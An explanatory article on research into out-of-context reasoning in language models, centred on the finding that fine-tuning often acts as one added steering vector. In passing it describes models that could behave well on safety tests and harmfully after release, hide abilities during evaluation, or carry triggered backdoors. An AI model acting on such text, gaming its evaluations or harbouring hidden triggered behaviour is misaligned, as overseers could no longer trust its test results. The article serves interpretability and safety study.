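# Out-of-context reasoning explained by steering vectors: the 2025 finding of Wang, Engels and colleagues

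## What out-of-context reasoning is and why it seemed striking

In out-of-context reasoning (OOCR), a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, reaches a conclusion that seems to need intermediate steps, but those steps appear in neither the prompt nor the model's output. Often a model works through a problem in writing, and a reader can follow the steps. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, using the prompt, what it has written so far, and its weights, the billions of numbers set by training.

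The best-known cases of out-of-context reasoning come from fine-tuning, the further training of a model on a smaller, specific dataset. After fine-tuning, some models state or use facts that no training example contained. In July 2025, Wang, Engels and colleagues proposed in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* that many of these cases have a simple cause inside the model. This was notable because earlier researchers had described the same cases in terms of inference and self-awareness.

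This account follows the definition in *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs*, a short primer from March 2026 (Evans, 2026). In out-of-context reasoning, a model reaches a conclusion that takes non-trivial reasoning, but none of that reasoning appears in its context window (the prompt and the answer so far). Owain Evans also co-wrote all three studies described below. His primer uses the term for two rather different things.

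Suppose someone asks a model who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year Taylor Swift was born, and tells it to answer immediately. To reach the right answer, Camilo José Cela, the model needs the year, 1989, and then that year's laureate. Doing this without writing out the steps is called two-hop reasoning. Evans presumes that the model combines the two facts during its forward pass, the single run through the network that produces a token. He admits that one often can't be sure the model hasn't memorised the answer, so researchers look for questions that nobody is likely to have written down before.

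In inductive OOCR, the kind the 2025 finding concerns, a model trains on many separate facts that share a hidden structure and can then describe that structure with no examples in the prompt. Evans remarks that some of the reasoning could be said to happen during training, as the model learns a way to compress the data. If so, a model that answers correctly may have nothing left to work out when it is asked.

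### A chatbot that answers in German

Evans credits the phrase "out-of-context" to Dmitrii Krasheninnikov and colleagues, and the first definition to Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*. The 2023 paper was mainly about situational awareness, meaning a model's awareness that it is a model and its ability to recognise whether it is being tested or deployed. Berglund, Stickland and colleagues worried that such a model could use documents about the tests, read during training, to score well on safety tests and then act harmfully after release. The test prompt would not quote those documents, so the model would have to recall them unaided and act on them, an ability the researchers could measure.

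They invented seven chatbots and wrote a one-sentence description of each. Pangolin, for instance, answers in German, and Aardvark responds to a country's name with its international calling code. They fine-tuned GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, on the descriptions but not on any examples of the chatbots' replies. Then they gave the model an English question marked as addressed to Pangolin and checked whether it replied in German.

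The first attempt, fine-tuning on 300 identical copies of each description, failed. The largest GPT-3 model scored at most 6% across the seven tasks, compared with 2% before fine-tuning, a difference the researchers attributed to noise. Accuracy rose to 17% when they used 300 different paraphrases of each description instead. Even small models learned to recall the descriptions. Acting on them was harder, and larger models did better at it in both the GPT-3 family and Meta's LLaMA-1 family.

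A harder version left Pangolin's name out of the prompt and mentioned only its maker, a fictional company called Latent AI, so the model had to combine two documents, one linking the company to Pangolin and one linking Pangolin to German. The best overall score was only 9%, from a LLaMA-1 model. But under one prompt GPT-3 replied in German to most of the questions, and Berglund and colleagues saw no way to explain this without out-of-context reasoning.

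They also built a toy version of the danger they had in mind. They used reinforcement learning to train LLaMA-7B models to write film reviews. A review earned up to one point for a positive tone and ten points for being in German, but the prompt did not mention the German bonus. Models already trained on the Pangolin descriptions were replying in German 88% of the time after 500 training steps. Control models, trained on the same data without the Pangolin documents, never found the bonus.

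The authors thought that models like GPT-3 had at best a weak form of situational awareness, and wrote that even near-perfect scores on their tests would not imply a dangerous form.

### A city without a name

The training documents had stated outright that Pangolin answers in German. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) instead trained models only on indirect observations of a hidden fact, then asked them for the fact itself. Most of their experiments used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, with Meta's Llama 3 on one task.

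In the Locations task, the hidden fact was the identity of a city. The model saw a codename such as "City 50337" and learned to predict the city's distance and direction from known cities, for example that it was 16,900 km from Sydney. The task used five hidden cities (Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos), with about 5,000 training examples for each. The authors used only known cities at least 2,000 km away, so that no example would reveal the answer by naming a nearby city. They also added noise to the distances so that the model could not match them against figures it had memorised. Identifying City 50337 as Paris therefore requires combining information from more than one example.

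When the authors then asked the fine-tuned GPT-3.5 models to name the city behind a codename, the models answered correctly 56% of the time on average. They could also use the city's identity to answer other questions. When a multiple-choice question asked for a common food in the hidden city, and the wrong options were foods from neighbouring countries, the models assigned 57% probability to the correct option.

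The Functions task used arithmetic instead of cities. Treutlein and colleagues gave each of 19 simple functions, such as adding 14 or dividing by 3 and rounding down, a random six-letter codename, and GPT-3.5 learned to predict the output for a given input. For eight of the functions, the training set also included combinations, such as one function applied to the result of another. They never trained the model to define a function, but it could write correct Python definitions for most of the simple ones and work out the input from an output. It had more trouble with functions that both multiply and add. To rule out lucky guesses, they checked how often the model gave the same definition when they asked about a different codename.

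The authors also put up to 200 of the training examples directly into the prompt of a GPT-3.5 model that had not been fine-tuned, and did not let it reason in writing. It did worse than the fine-tuned models on every task. They concluded that the fine-tuned models were probably not recalling old examples and reasoning from them when questioned, and had more likely learned the hidden value during fine-tuning. They acknowledged that they had not tried to get the best performance from the prompted model. They also wondered whether the codename helped by giving the model something to associate with what it learned, so they designed a task without names, in which each training example came from one of two unidentified functions. Models still beat the baseline at identifying the pair, though their scores were poor in absolute terms.

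Treutlein and colleagues described this as the ability to "infer and verbalize" latent structure. They worried that censoring training data might not be enough to remove dangerous knowledge. A developer might delete every statement of a fact about making a pathogen, for example, but a model could still piece it together from scattered hints left behind. Overseers would find this knowledge hard to monitor because the training data would not state it explicitly. Treutlein and colleagues did not think this was happening yet. They called the ability unreliable and thought then-current models were unlikely to show it in cases that matter for safety, which would need far more complex reasoning.

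### Models that describe their own habits

In January 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues, in *Tell me about yourself*, applied the same method with a tendency in the model's own behaviour as the hidden structure. In one setting they fine-tuned models on choices between a risky and a safe option, in which the risky option was always chosen. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), which later reworked the experiment, gives the example of an even chance of a large reward against a smaller but certain one. The training data did not label either option as risky, but the fine-tuned model described itself as "risk-loving", according to Evans's summary of the result.

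The questions that elicit such answers are direct. Bozoukov and colleagues asked their models to say in one word whether they preferred risk or safety, or to rate their appetite for risk from 0 to 100. They also told the models that they had been fine-tuned to choose between lotteries in a particular way, and asked them which way.

Betley and colleagues found similar self-reports in other settings. A model trained on examples of insecure code could state "The code I write is insecure", an example that *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) cites. Another setting was a game called Make Me Say, in which the model tries to get its conversation partner to say a certain word without using the word or revealing its aim.

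The most surprising case involved backdoors. A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only under a rare condition, such as a particular string of characters in the prompt, and so a tester who does not know the condition will probably miss it. Betley and colleagues trained models to choose riskily when a trigger was present and safely otherwise, and found that the models could report having a backdoor. (Wang and colleagues later had little success with this test.)

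The subtitle of the 2025 paper states that language models "are aware of their learned behaviors". This ability became known as behavioural self-awareness, meaning that a model can describe a tendency it learned in training without having been trained to describe it. It is less clear what that awareness consists of. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, point out that the training data never contained a statement such as "this model is risk-seeking", so the model cannot be repeating one. But they leave open two explanations, which would produce the same behaviour. The model may have some introspective access to its tendencies. Or perhaps the training that made it choose risky options also made it describe itself as risk-seeking, without any introspection.

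The result does not seem limited to one set of models. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models on wrong trivia answers or insecure code, which made them broadly harmful. They then fine-tuned the models on correct data in the same domain. The models rated themselves as much more harmful after the first stage, then as less harmful again after the second.

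People drew opposite lessons for safety. A model that can describe its own tendencies might disclose a backdoor or a harmful policy that its developers had missed. Vaugrante and colleagues trace this use to Betley's paper. Bozoukov and colleagues stress the risk that a model with a good grasp of its own abilities might be better at hiding them during an evaluation.

### What could change inside the model

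None of these experiments looked inside the models as they answered. Treutlein and colleagues did most of their fine-tuning through OpenAI's commercial service, which gives no access to a model's internals, and they suggested studying the mechanism in future work. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, likewise notes that research on self-reports had mostly not involved internal activations.

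Activations are the lists of numbers that a model computes at each layer for each token. Unlike the weights, which stay fixed after training, they differ from one prompt to the next. Each list is a vector, a point in a space with many dimensions, and directions in that space often correspond to recognisable concepts. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (Kutsyk and Zieliński, 2026) mentions truth and falsehood, persona traits and behavioural policies as examples. Adding such a direction to the activations strengthens the concept in the model's output, and subtracting it weakens the concept.

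A vector added for this purpose is called a steering vector. Researchers can make one by comparing activations. Lindsey, for example, recorded a model's activations on a prompt in capital letters and subtracted its activations on a control prompt to get a vector for "all caps". Researchers can also start from an arbitrary vector and adjust it by gradient descent, the method of small corrections used to train the models themselves, until adding it produces the desired output. In either case the model's weights don't change, and the vector is the same for every prompt.

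Fine-tuning is much more flexible. Wang and colleagues, like many researchers, used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a form of fine-tuning that takes less computing power. LoRA freezes the model's original weights and trains a small correction alongside them. The rank of the correction is the number of independent directions in which it can change a layer's output. Even a small correction can vary with its input, so it may push the activations one way for one prompt, another way for a second, and hardly at all for a third.

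Wang and colleagues reported that in many of the known cases of out-of-context reasoning, fine-tuning does little more than add what amounts to one constant steering vector, which pushes the activations towards a concept the model already had. The models had concepts of Paris and of risk before this training, and they could already answer questions about French food. Fine-tuning could instead have built something more elaborate. A model that learns to call City 50337 Paris might have stored a new fact and a way to retrieve it for questions about countries and food. A model that describes itself as risk-seeking might have formed a representation of its own behaviour and learned to use it.

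## The experiments: when a fine-tune amounts to one added vector

### What a LoRA correction can add

A language model is a stack of layers. In each layer an attention block moves information between tokens, and then an MLP block processes each token separately. Both blocks work largely by multiplying vectors by big matrices of weights. *LoRA* (2021), the paper that introduced the method, builds the correction to such a matrix, W₀, out of two thin matrices, A and B. For an input vector x, the output becomes

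W₀x + (α/r)BAx

where r is the rank and α is a constant that sets the strength of the correction. A boils x down to r numbers, and B turns those numbers back into a full-sized vector. B starts out as all zeros, so the correction adds nothing until training begins.

LoRA always adds a vector to the activations, because the extra term (α/r)BAx is a vector whatever the model learns. The open question is how much that vector changes from one token to the next. At rank 1 its direction cannot change, because B is a single column and A only sets the number that multiplies it. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (Meral, Oktay and colleagues, 2026), a study of image and video generators, describes a rank-1 LoRA as a steering vector with an input-dependent weight. Bozoukov and colleagues later used rank 1, so their adapters had a single direction from the start. Wang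 and colleagues used rank 64, with α = 32, so their added vector could point anywhere in a space of up to 64 dimensions. If it stays close to one line anyway, that is a result of training rather than of the adapter's rank.

The phrase "constant steering vector" can cover three different claims. The strictest is that the fine-tune adds the same vector s at every token of every prompt, so that activations h become h + s. A looser claim is that the added vectors all lie along one line but vary in length and sometimes point in the opposite direction. The activations then become h + c(x)v, where v is fixed and the number c(x) depends on the input. Such a model could still treat prompts very differently, strongly favouring risk in a question about money and hardly at all in a recipe. The third claim is that the vector is fixed but the researchers add it only at chosen tokens, such as the last token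 of a question. In that case the researchers decide where the vector applies, which a fine-tuned model would have to learn.

These differences can affect performance. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) trained fixed vectors to improve reasoning. It suggests that adding the same vector at every token may limit how well the vectors work, and tries LoRA so that the addition can vary.

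### Training one layer at a time

The team first experimented with risk-taking. For an initial version, they used 288 multiple-choice questions, each with a safe and a risky option. One question asked the model to choose between posting a meme certain to get 100 likes and one that would get either 1,000 or none. They trained one copy of Gemma 3 12B, Google's open-weight model, to choose the risky options and another to choose the safe ones, using 80% of the questions for training and the rest for validation.

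Rank-4 LoRA on every layer reached about 97% validation accuracy, and LoRA on any single layer from roughly 18 to 28 did as well. The team then asked the model ten questions about its own attitude to risk, which it had not been trained to answer. Single-layer training generalised slightly less well to these questions than training every layer, but it came close in the middle layers.

For the paper, Wang and colleagues switched to rank-64 LoRA and added the Locations and Functions tasks, which use codenamed cities and functions. They compared applying LoRA to all three MLP matrices in every layer with applying it only to the down-projection, the matrix that produces the MLP block's output, in a single layer. If only that matrix changes, everything the model learns in fine-tuning must pass through the vectors added there, which makes the change much easier to study.

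On the risk task, fine-tuning a single layer between about layers 20 and 30 worked as well as fine-tuning all of them, with a peak around layer 22. The best layer was 2 for the function f(x) = 3x + 2 and 15 for the city of Tokyo. Tokyo worked less well, with accuracy reaching what the authors call a non-trivial level only in layers 14 to 16.

LoRA on all layers showed almost no out-of-context reasoning on Functions and Locations. Wang, Engels and colleagues think the single-layer version did better because it avoided overfitting, or learning the particulars of the training examples instead of something more general. That seems plausible, but the all-layer result narrows the finding. Treutlein and colleagues had demonstrated this reasoning mostly on GPT-3.5, and Gemma did not reproduce their results when training could change every layer. For cities and functions, the steering-vector account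 describes a kind of out-of-context reasoning that appears in Gemma when training is confined to one well-chosen layer. GPT-3.5 may have learned that City 50337 was Paris in some other way.

### Do the added vectors agree?

To see what a single-layer LoRA had learned, Wang and colleagues took the MLP block's output with the adapter and subtracted its output without it, which leaves just the added vector. They did this for the last 20 tokens of the first training example and the last 20 tokens of an unrelated passage, about Nelson's pursuit of the French and Spanish fleet in 1805. (They avoided the first few tokens of each text, where the added vectors sometimes became very large.)

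That gave 40 vectors and 780 possible pairs. For each pair they computed the absolute value of the cosine similarity, which is the dot product of the two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. Nearly all the results were close to 1 for risk, safety, Functions and Locations. So the adapter was adding vectors along the same line, even in a passage of naval history unrelated to the task.

This result is limited because the absolute value removes the sign and cosine similarity ignores length. Suppose the adapter adds (6, 8) at one token and (-3, -4) at another. The dot product is -50 and the lengths are 10 and 5, so the cosine similarity is -1 and its absolute value is 1. The pair gets a perfect score although the second vector is half as long as the first and points the opposite way. An adapter could therefore pass this test even if it pushed towards risk in one prompt and towards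 caution in the next, or if it added very little on the naval passage.

The test therefore supports the looser claim that the vectors lie along the same line. Wang, Engels and colleagues are careful here, writing that LoRA has learned to "(conditionally) add a vector along a single direction". In the abstract they make the stronger claim that the fine-tuning "essentially adds a constant steering vector".

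The evidence for the safety model is somewhat better. In the first version of the experiment, the team ran a passage about poetry, about 90 tokens long, through the model and compared the added vectors in pairs. The signed cosine similarities were all close to 1, except for pairs involving the first token. The vectors therefore did not flip direction, at least within that passage, though their lengths could have varied.

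### Replacing LoRA with a fixed vector

A stronger test is to replace the adapter with one fixed vector and see whether the model still passes the out-of-context test. Wang and colleagues extracted such vectors from trained adapters in two ways and called them natural steering vectors. One method took the first principal component of the vectors an adapter added at 20 tokens, which is roughly the single direction that accounts for most of them. The other scaled the 20 vectors to the same length and averaged them. To set the strength, they measured how far the adapter's additions went along the chosen direction on average.

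This procedure would fail on the two vectors from the example above. They average to zero once scaled to equal length. The principal component gives their common line, but their projections onto it are 10 and -5, which average 2.5. The extracted vector is then about (1.5, 2), which is much too weak for the first token and points the wrong way for the second. If an adapter depends on changes of size or sign, a fixed vector extracted from it should do badly.

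On f(x) = 3x + 2, natural vectors matched LoRA in early layers, where LoRA also worked best. In other layers, the vectors did worse and their results varied more. Wang, Engels and colleagues argue that the fact that the vectors work at all is evidence that the LoRA solution resembles a steering vector. That seems right for the early layers, where a fixed vector worked as well as the adapter.

The shortfall elsewhere is harder to interpret. The adapter may have responded to its input in ways no constant vector could copy, or the extraction may have missed a good constant vector. Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026) worked out part of the mathematics in *First-Order Steering*. They convert LoRA adapters into steering vectors by treating the adapter's effect on a layer as proportional to the adapter's strength. The effect still depends on the input, so they average it over a sample of activations.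 They prove an upper bound on the resulting error, which grows with how sharply the effect changes from one input to another and with how far apart the inputs are. Averaging therefore loses little when the adapter's effect is already close to constant.

But even when the average change in activations works poorly, other fixed vectors may still work well. Meral and colleagues tried to imitate an image generator that reinforcement learning had made better at rendering text. Adding the average change in its activations to the original model recovered only 21.5% of the improvement. When they instead fitted a set of fixed vectors, the same for every prompt, to reproduce the tuned model's outputs, they recovered 94.4%. Although their image generator is very different from Gemma trained on codenames, this result is a reason not to read too much into the weaker results of the natural vectors.

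### What the vectors seem to mean

If fine-tuning pushes the model towards a concept, it might be possible to identify the concept from the vector. Wang and colleagues tried this with the logit lens, which compares a vector directly with the model's output tokens and lists the tokens that the vector most promotes.

It worked well for the safety vector at layer 22. The top tokens included "cautious", "limiting" and words for reduction in more than one language. In the first version of the experiment, "thrilling" and "exhilarating" were at the opposite end of the list. Wang, Engels and colleagues also checked the top ten tokens for the risk and safety vectors at layers 20 to 29 by hand. Many were related to risk or safety, and the proportion fell at roughly the same layers as accuracy.

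The top tokens for the natural Tokyo vector included "teger", "URI" and "engender", along with fragments in several scripts, and had no visible connection with Japan. Wang, Engels and colleagues report that natural vectors for the other tasks did not appear interpretable either. The vectors may still represent the concepts in their tasks, because the logit lens skips the rest of the network, while a vector added at layer 2 or 15 passes through many more layers before it affects a word. But no one has decoded "Tokyo" from the Tokyo vector, and the evidence that it stands for Tokyo is that the model gives more correct answers about the city when LoRA pushes along that vector.

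### Training a vector from scratch

Wang, Engels and colleagues also trained steering vectors without LoRA. They froze the model, started from a random vector of length 1 and trained only that vector by gradient descent. Every method did poorly on the backdoor task, but on risk, safety, Functions and Locations, the learned vectors did as well as single-layer LoRA or better on the out-of-context tests. This is the most direct evidence in the paper that one vector can be enough, though it does not prove that LoRA arrives at the same solution. In the first version of the risk experiment, the learned safety vector had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 with the one extracted from LoRA, and it was harder to interpret with the logit lens.

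For the risk task, Wang and colleagues added the learned vector only at the last token before the answer. For Functions and Locations, they added it only at the codename, so when the codename does not appear, the model runs exactly as it did before training. For the exact position, the paper refers in one place to the codename's tokens and in another to its last token.

This is closer to giving a word a new meaning than to shifting the whole model. In a similar experiment, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (*Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, 2025) added an invented word to a smaller Gemma model and trained only its embedding, the vector that represents the word when it enters the network. They put the word into requests such as "Give me a … answer" and trained the embedding so that the model gave answers of a certain kind, for instance wrong or very short ones.

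The frozen model could then describe the word, although it had never been trained on a description. It described the word for wrong answers as "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers". Hewitt and colleagues checked such descriptions by putting them into the prompt in place of the word and measuring whether the answers changed in the same way. Across seven concepts, the invented words moved the model's behaviour on average 92% of the way from its default to that of the training examples, and the model's longer descriptions moved it 83% of the way.

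A codename vector works much like an embedding, except that it enters the network later. Training only has to add something at "City 50337" that makes the later layers process it as Paris. The model can then use the information about Paris it already contains.

Wang and colleagues computed an obvious candidate for that link by averaging the model's activations over many uses of a real name, such as "London", and subtracting its activations on the codename. Adding this difference at the codename should roughly turn the codename's activations into the real name's, and in early layers this "naïve" vector did perform well on the out-of-context test.

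The learned vectors had very low cosine similarity with the naïve vectors, and a function's learned vector was no closer to its own naïve vector than to those of other functions. Wang, Engels and colleagues also trained a vector for the same function five times from different random starting points, and the five results had little in common.

So there is no single "Paris vector" or "divide by four vector" that training must find. After seeing the mismatch in the risk experiment, the team had suggested that many directions might be equivalent. For example, if the later layers responded only to the first number in a vector, (1, 5, 0) and (1, 0, 5) would have exactly the same effect, although their cosine similarity is about 0.04. Real layers are far more complicated, and the paper does not establish that this is why the directions differ.

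### The authors' "fuzzy" hypothesis

Wang and colleagues propose a hypothesis they call "fuzzy". In their account, the base model already represents the concept in question, and its circuits, the parts of the network that work together on particular tasks, use that representation for many purposes. Training a LoRA adapter or a single vector finds a direction that activates this representation. For example, treating City 50337 as Paris makes its distance from Sydney easier to predict, and also lets the model name the city's food.

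The risk experiments fit the steering-vector explanation best, because there the vector promotes words a person would recognise. For cities and functions, the evidence is the model's answers. Wang, Engels and colleagues write that training finds "this vector", which is hard to reconcile with their five training runs finding five different ones. Their results fit better with the claim that training finds one of many vectors with a similar effect in later layers.

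The hypothesis also doesn't explain why training finds a general concept when it could memorise the examples. With the same model and tasks, all-layer LoRA largely failed to generalise on Functions and Locations. Wang, Engels and colleagues suggest that the way forward may be to study when training finds "simple and generalizing representations", and those failures would be a good place to start.

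## What the finding implies about self-awareness and inference

The risk experiments of Wang and colleagues suggest a deflationary view of behavioural self-awareness:

1. One vector, trained only on choices, produces both those choices and the untrained self-description.
2. Training therefore need not have created a separate ability to observe oneself.
3. The base model already had the concept of risk, and circuits that use it both to choose and to describe. Training only had to activate the concept.

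The paper hardly discusses self-awareness. The argument about it comes mostly from *Interim Research Report*, the forum post where the team published the first version of the risk experiment. They wrote there that their results "might imply" that the model has no separate awareness mechanism, and that more interesting kinds of self-awareness might require more complex behaviours or models.

A commenter on the original study by Betley and colleagues proposed a similar explanation in terms of characters. A language model learns from text by and about many kinds of people, and fine-tuning on risky choices might narrow the model to the kind who take risks and say so when asked. The commenter expected models to describe themselves much less well if their behaviour matched no one in the original training data. Evans replied that the game Make Me Say was presumably extremely rare in that data and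 very unlike a taste for risk. The commenter was not persuaded, because a character who tries to make someone else say something did not seem unusual. Wang and colleagues did not test the game, so their results don't settle the disagreement.

### Where the vector takes effect

If self-description had its own mechanism, the vector might affect it at different layers from those where it affects choices. The team checked this with four sets of ten questions:

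- questions about the model's own attitude to risk
- the same questions, reworded to remove "you"
- choices between a risky and a safe option in a new format
- multiple-choice questions held back from the original training set

Wang, Engels and colleagues added the vector averaged from the layer-22 adapter at each of the model's 48 layers in turn. They doubled the strength in steps from 0.001 to 2.048, in both the risky and the safe direction, for about 46,000 runs in all. In each run they measured the gap between the model's scores for the risky and the safe answer. They then compared the largest shifts in this gap at each layer, using only the weaker strengths.

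The vector worked at roughly the same layers for all four sets. It may have worked at slightly later layers for the self-report questions, but the same was true of the reworded questions and the new choices, so the team thought the difference might come from the format of the training questions. Removing "you" made little difference. They concluded that the logic of self-awareness did not seem to be in a different MLP block from the logic of choosing.

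This evidence is limited because the experiment shows where the vector can enter the network and still change the answer, but not what the later layers do with it. Suppose one circuit chooses between options and another describes the model's character, and both read the concept of risk at around layer 25. The two would have similar layer profiles even if they had nothing else in common.

A still more deflationary possibility is that the vector affects the self-reports partly by favouring certain words. The team made sure that the model's next token on these questions would be either a risky or a safe answer, and their safety vector does promote words like "cautious". This explanation is less natural when the question asks for a rating from 1 to 10, and it can't explain the model's choices between risky and safe options. The model made those choices by answering with a single letter, and the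 team randomised whether A or B was the risky option, so the vector had to affect how the model judged the options.

### Could awareness need "something else"?

In a comment on the report, Josh Levy argued that another account fits the results equally well. Fine-tuning might change both the model's tendencies and its awareness of them, with a weaker effect on awareness. A vector extracted from the fine-tune would then include both changes, and adding it would shift choices and self-reports in the same direction. Levy pointed out that the vector had less effect on the self-report questions. He also doubted that removing "you" provided a real comparison, since asking whether safety or risk is better is much like asking which the model prefers. In his view, awareness might still need "something else".

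One of the report's authors agreed that the evidence was not conclusive, and suggested trying a setting where the self-report is less similar to the trained behaviour. The author did not accept the point about the size of the effect, because the four sets contain different questions. It is fairer to compare the effect across layers within a set.

Later work makes Levy's alternative more concrete. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, steered four open-weight models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They measured behaviour with two games from psychology, in which a player keeps turning over cards or pumping up a balloon for a growing reward, at the risk of losing it. They measured self-reports with two questionnaires, one on personality and one on willingness to take particular risks. They built vectors in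 nine ways and compared each with random vectors, counting an effect only if it was more than 3.5 standard deviations from the average for the random vectors.

Vectors built from the models' own choices in a game passed this threshold in all 16 tests of behaviour, but had only weak and inconsistent effects on the questionnaires. Vectors built from descriptions of personality passed it in 31 of 40 tests of self-report but in none of the 40 tests of behaviour. Vectors built from instructions such as "Take maximum risks" often affected both. But when the researchers removed components linked to surface cues, such as a preference for larger quantities, only 32% of the effect on behaviour remained.

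They then mixed a vector that moved behaviour with one that moved self-reports. If B and S are the two vectors, each scaled to length 1, the mixture is

(1 − β)B + sβS

rescaled to length 1, where β sets the share of S and s is either 1 or −1. With s = 1, behaviour and self-report moved together in 91% of cases. With s = −1, they moved in opposite directions in 69% to 89% of cases, depending on the model, so that a model could describe itself as more cautious while taking more risks.

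The mixture is a single vector that changes both the model's behavior and its self-reports, but the vector's two parts work almost independently. Finding both effects in one vector therefore does not show that one mechanism produces them.

It doesn't follow that Wang and colleagues' vector is such a mixture. They trained it only on choices, so nothing in training rewarded adding a part that affects only self-reports. Choices and self-reports must already have been linked somewhere in Gemma. Kocielnik and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on risky choices may strengthen a link that is weak in the base model. That could be true of ordinary fine-tuning, but a steering vector doesn't change the weights, so it can only use links that already exist.

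The training data may explain much of the difference between the two studies. Kocielnik and colleagues took each choice vector from a single game. The vector kept only 7% of its effect in the other game, so it hardly represented risk in general. Wang and colleagues trained on a wide range of scenarios, which would favour a more general concept.

### A latent ability

Another commenter on the interim report accepted the mechanism but took the vector as a sign that self-awareness was ["structurally latent"](S8) rather than trivial.

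The model's representations of behaviour were already aligned with its ways of describing a self, so training on one easily carried over to the other as a side effect. Someone else replied that this is arguably true of humans too.

On this view, the vector switches on an ability the model already had, and that ability could be complicated. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), which Atticus Wang co-wrote, gives an example. The researchers added a vector for a concept such as "bread" to the activations of Gemma 3 27B and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. They found features in the later layers that promote the answer "No" by default. An injected vector activates many features in earlier layers that together suppress this default and let the model answer "Yes".

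They then trained one constant vector on 400 concepts to improve these reports. On 100 other concepts, the detection rate rose by about 75 percentage points, with no false alarms. They concluded that the vector mainly amplified components already in the model. Someone who looked only at what training had added would have found the vector but missed the mechanism it depended on.

Noticing an injected vector is a different task from describing one's attitude to risk, and here the researchers trained the model on the reports themselves, so the result doesn't show that Gemma's risk reports involve introspection. It does show why a simple change to a model is poor evidence that the resulting ability is simple. The deflationary argument supports the claim that fine-tuning did not give the model an ability to observe itself, but leaves open whether the base model already had one.

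### How a constant vector can produce a backdoor

Backdoors look like the hardest case for the steering-vector account. Wang and colleagues trained Gemma to choose the risky option when the prompt contained a trigger and the safe option otherwise. They added the vector at the last token whether or not the trigger was there, yet the model chose correctly almost every time on examples it had not seen in training.

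Their proposed explanation relies on how attention moves information between tokens. The last token has a query vector, and every token it can attend to has a key and a value. The better a token's key matches the query, the more of its value attention copies to the last token. If h is the last token's activation vector and W turns activations into queries, adding a steering vector x changes the query from Wh to W(h + x). Without the rescaling that real models apply, this would change the match with a key k by (Wx)·k. This depends on k, so the same x can greatly increase attention to one token and have no effect on attention to another.

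For example, suppose the last token attends equally to 20 tokens, so each gets a 5% share of its attention. Shares are proportional to e raised to the matching score. If the steering vector adds 4 to the trigger's score and nothing to the others, the trigger's share rises to about 74%. Wang and colleagues suggest that some of the values at the trigger happen to point in the direction of risk, so the extra attention would add that direction to the last token's activations. Without the trigger, the last token would have no such values to copy.

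To test this hypothesis, Wang, Engels and colleagues ran the steered model but replaced the last token's queries with those from the base model. When they did this in every layer, the backdoor stopped working, so the vector's effect on attention seems to be necessary. They call this evidence preliminary, and it does not show that the values at the trigger point towards risk. The hypothesis also does not explain why the model chooses the safe option without the trigger, though the same vector might also add a constant push towards caution.

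Steering does not usually work this way. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026) found that vectors controlling refusal lost only about 9% of their performance when attention patterns could not change. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues, 2025) found that a reasoning vector in the second-to-last layer left attention patterns largely unchanged.

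### The models did not report their backdoors

Wang and colleagues' backdoor experiment shows that a constant vector can produce conditional behaviour, but leaves open whether one can produce awareness of a backdoor. Their abstract states that the results "hold even for" backdoors, and that adding a vector unconditionally is enough. This is true of the trained behaviour, but the out-of-context test was whether the model could report having a backdoor, and every method scored below the original model on that test. In the body of the paper, they call the task a failure of out-of-context reasoning and note that the failure doesn't count against steering vectors in particular, "because LoRA fails as well".

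In the first version of the experiment, the team asked about backdoors in ten different ways, with the answers in both orders. Contrary to what Betley and colleagues had found, the original model and a control model for which the trigger did not predict risky choices reported a backdoor more often than the models that had one.

The team considered three explanations: chance, a model too small to have the self-awareness of GPT-4o, and a bug that reversed a sign. They repeated the experiment with the original study's design, in which the model behaves normally rather than safely when the trigger is absent. This time the control model reported a backdoor less often than the backdoored models, as expected, but the original model reported one just as often as the backdoored models. The team concluded that this ruled out a bug, but they could not decide between chance and model size.

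A commenter on *Interim Research Report* who had worked on the original study offered another explanation: training a model to play safe might also teach it to deny having a backdoor, because having one sounds unsafe. This fits the first result well, and would itself be a case of training on a narrow task activating a general concept. A team member replied that the second design, which had no training towards safety, had not worked either, but agreed that risk might be a bad subject for such experiments. The second design is not a clean test of the commenter's idea, because its models also learned the backdoor much less well.

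The commenter also suggested putting the trigger in the question, and the vector account gives some reason to try this. If risk enters the last token's activations only when the model can attend to the trigger, a question without the trigger gives the model little information about risk to use in its answer.

Kutsyk and Zieliński cite Wang and colleagues as having shown that self-report is "severely limited" for behaviours hidden behind narrow triggers. That is a broad conclusion to draw from one kind of backdoor in one model, but Kutsyk and Zieliński's own experiments also support it. They used versions of Qwen3-14B with hidden behaviours, such as switching to French after a rare token. For each behaviour, they computed a direction by comparing activations on the fine-tuning data with those on ordinary prompts. They then trained an extra LoRA adapter that pulled the model's activations towards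 this direction while the model answered general questions about itself.

With the adapter, the models could describe all seven hidden behaviours. An adapter trained towards a random direction produced no such descriptions, so their content seems to come from the behaviour's direction. But steering did not have the same effect in the one case where the researchers tried it instead of training an adapter. At least for some backdoors, the information may be present in the model without shaping its descriptions of itself, and adding a fixed vector may not be enough to link the two.

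### Inference during training

The earlier behavioural results don't depend on what happens inside the model. Betley's models still described their own tendencies, and Treutlein's models still named the hidden cities. Developers therefore have the same reasons as before to be concerned about whether a model will reveal a tendency or act on a fact that its training data only implied.

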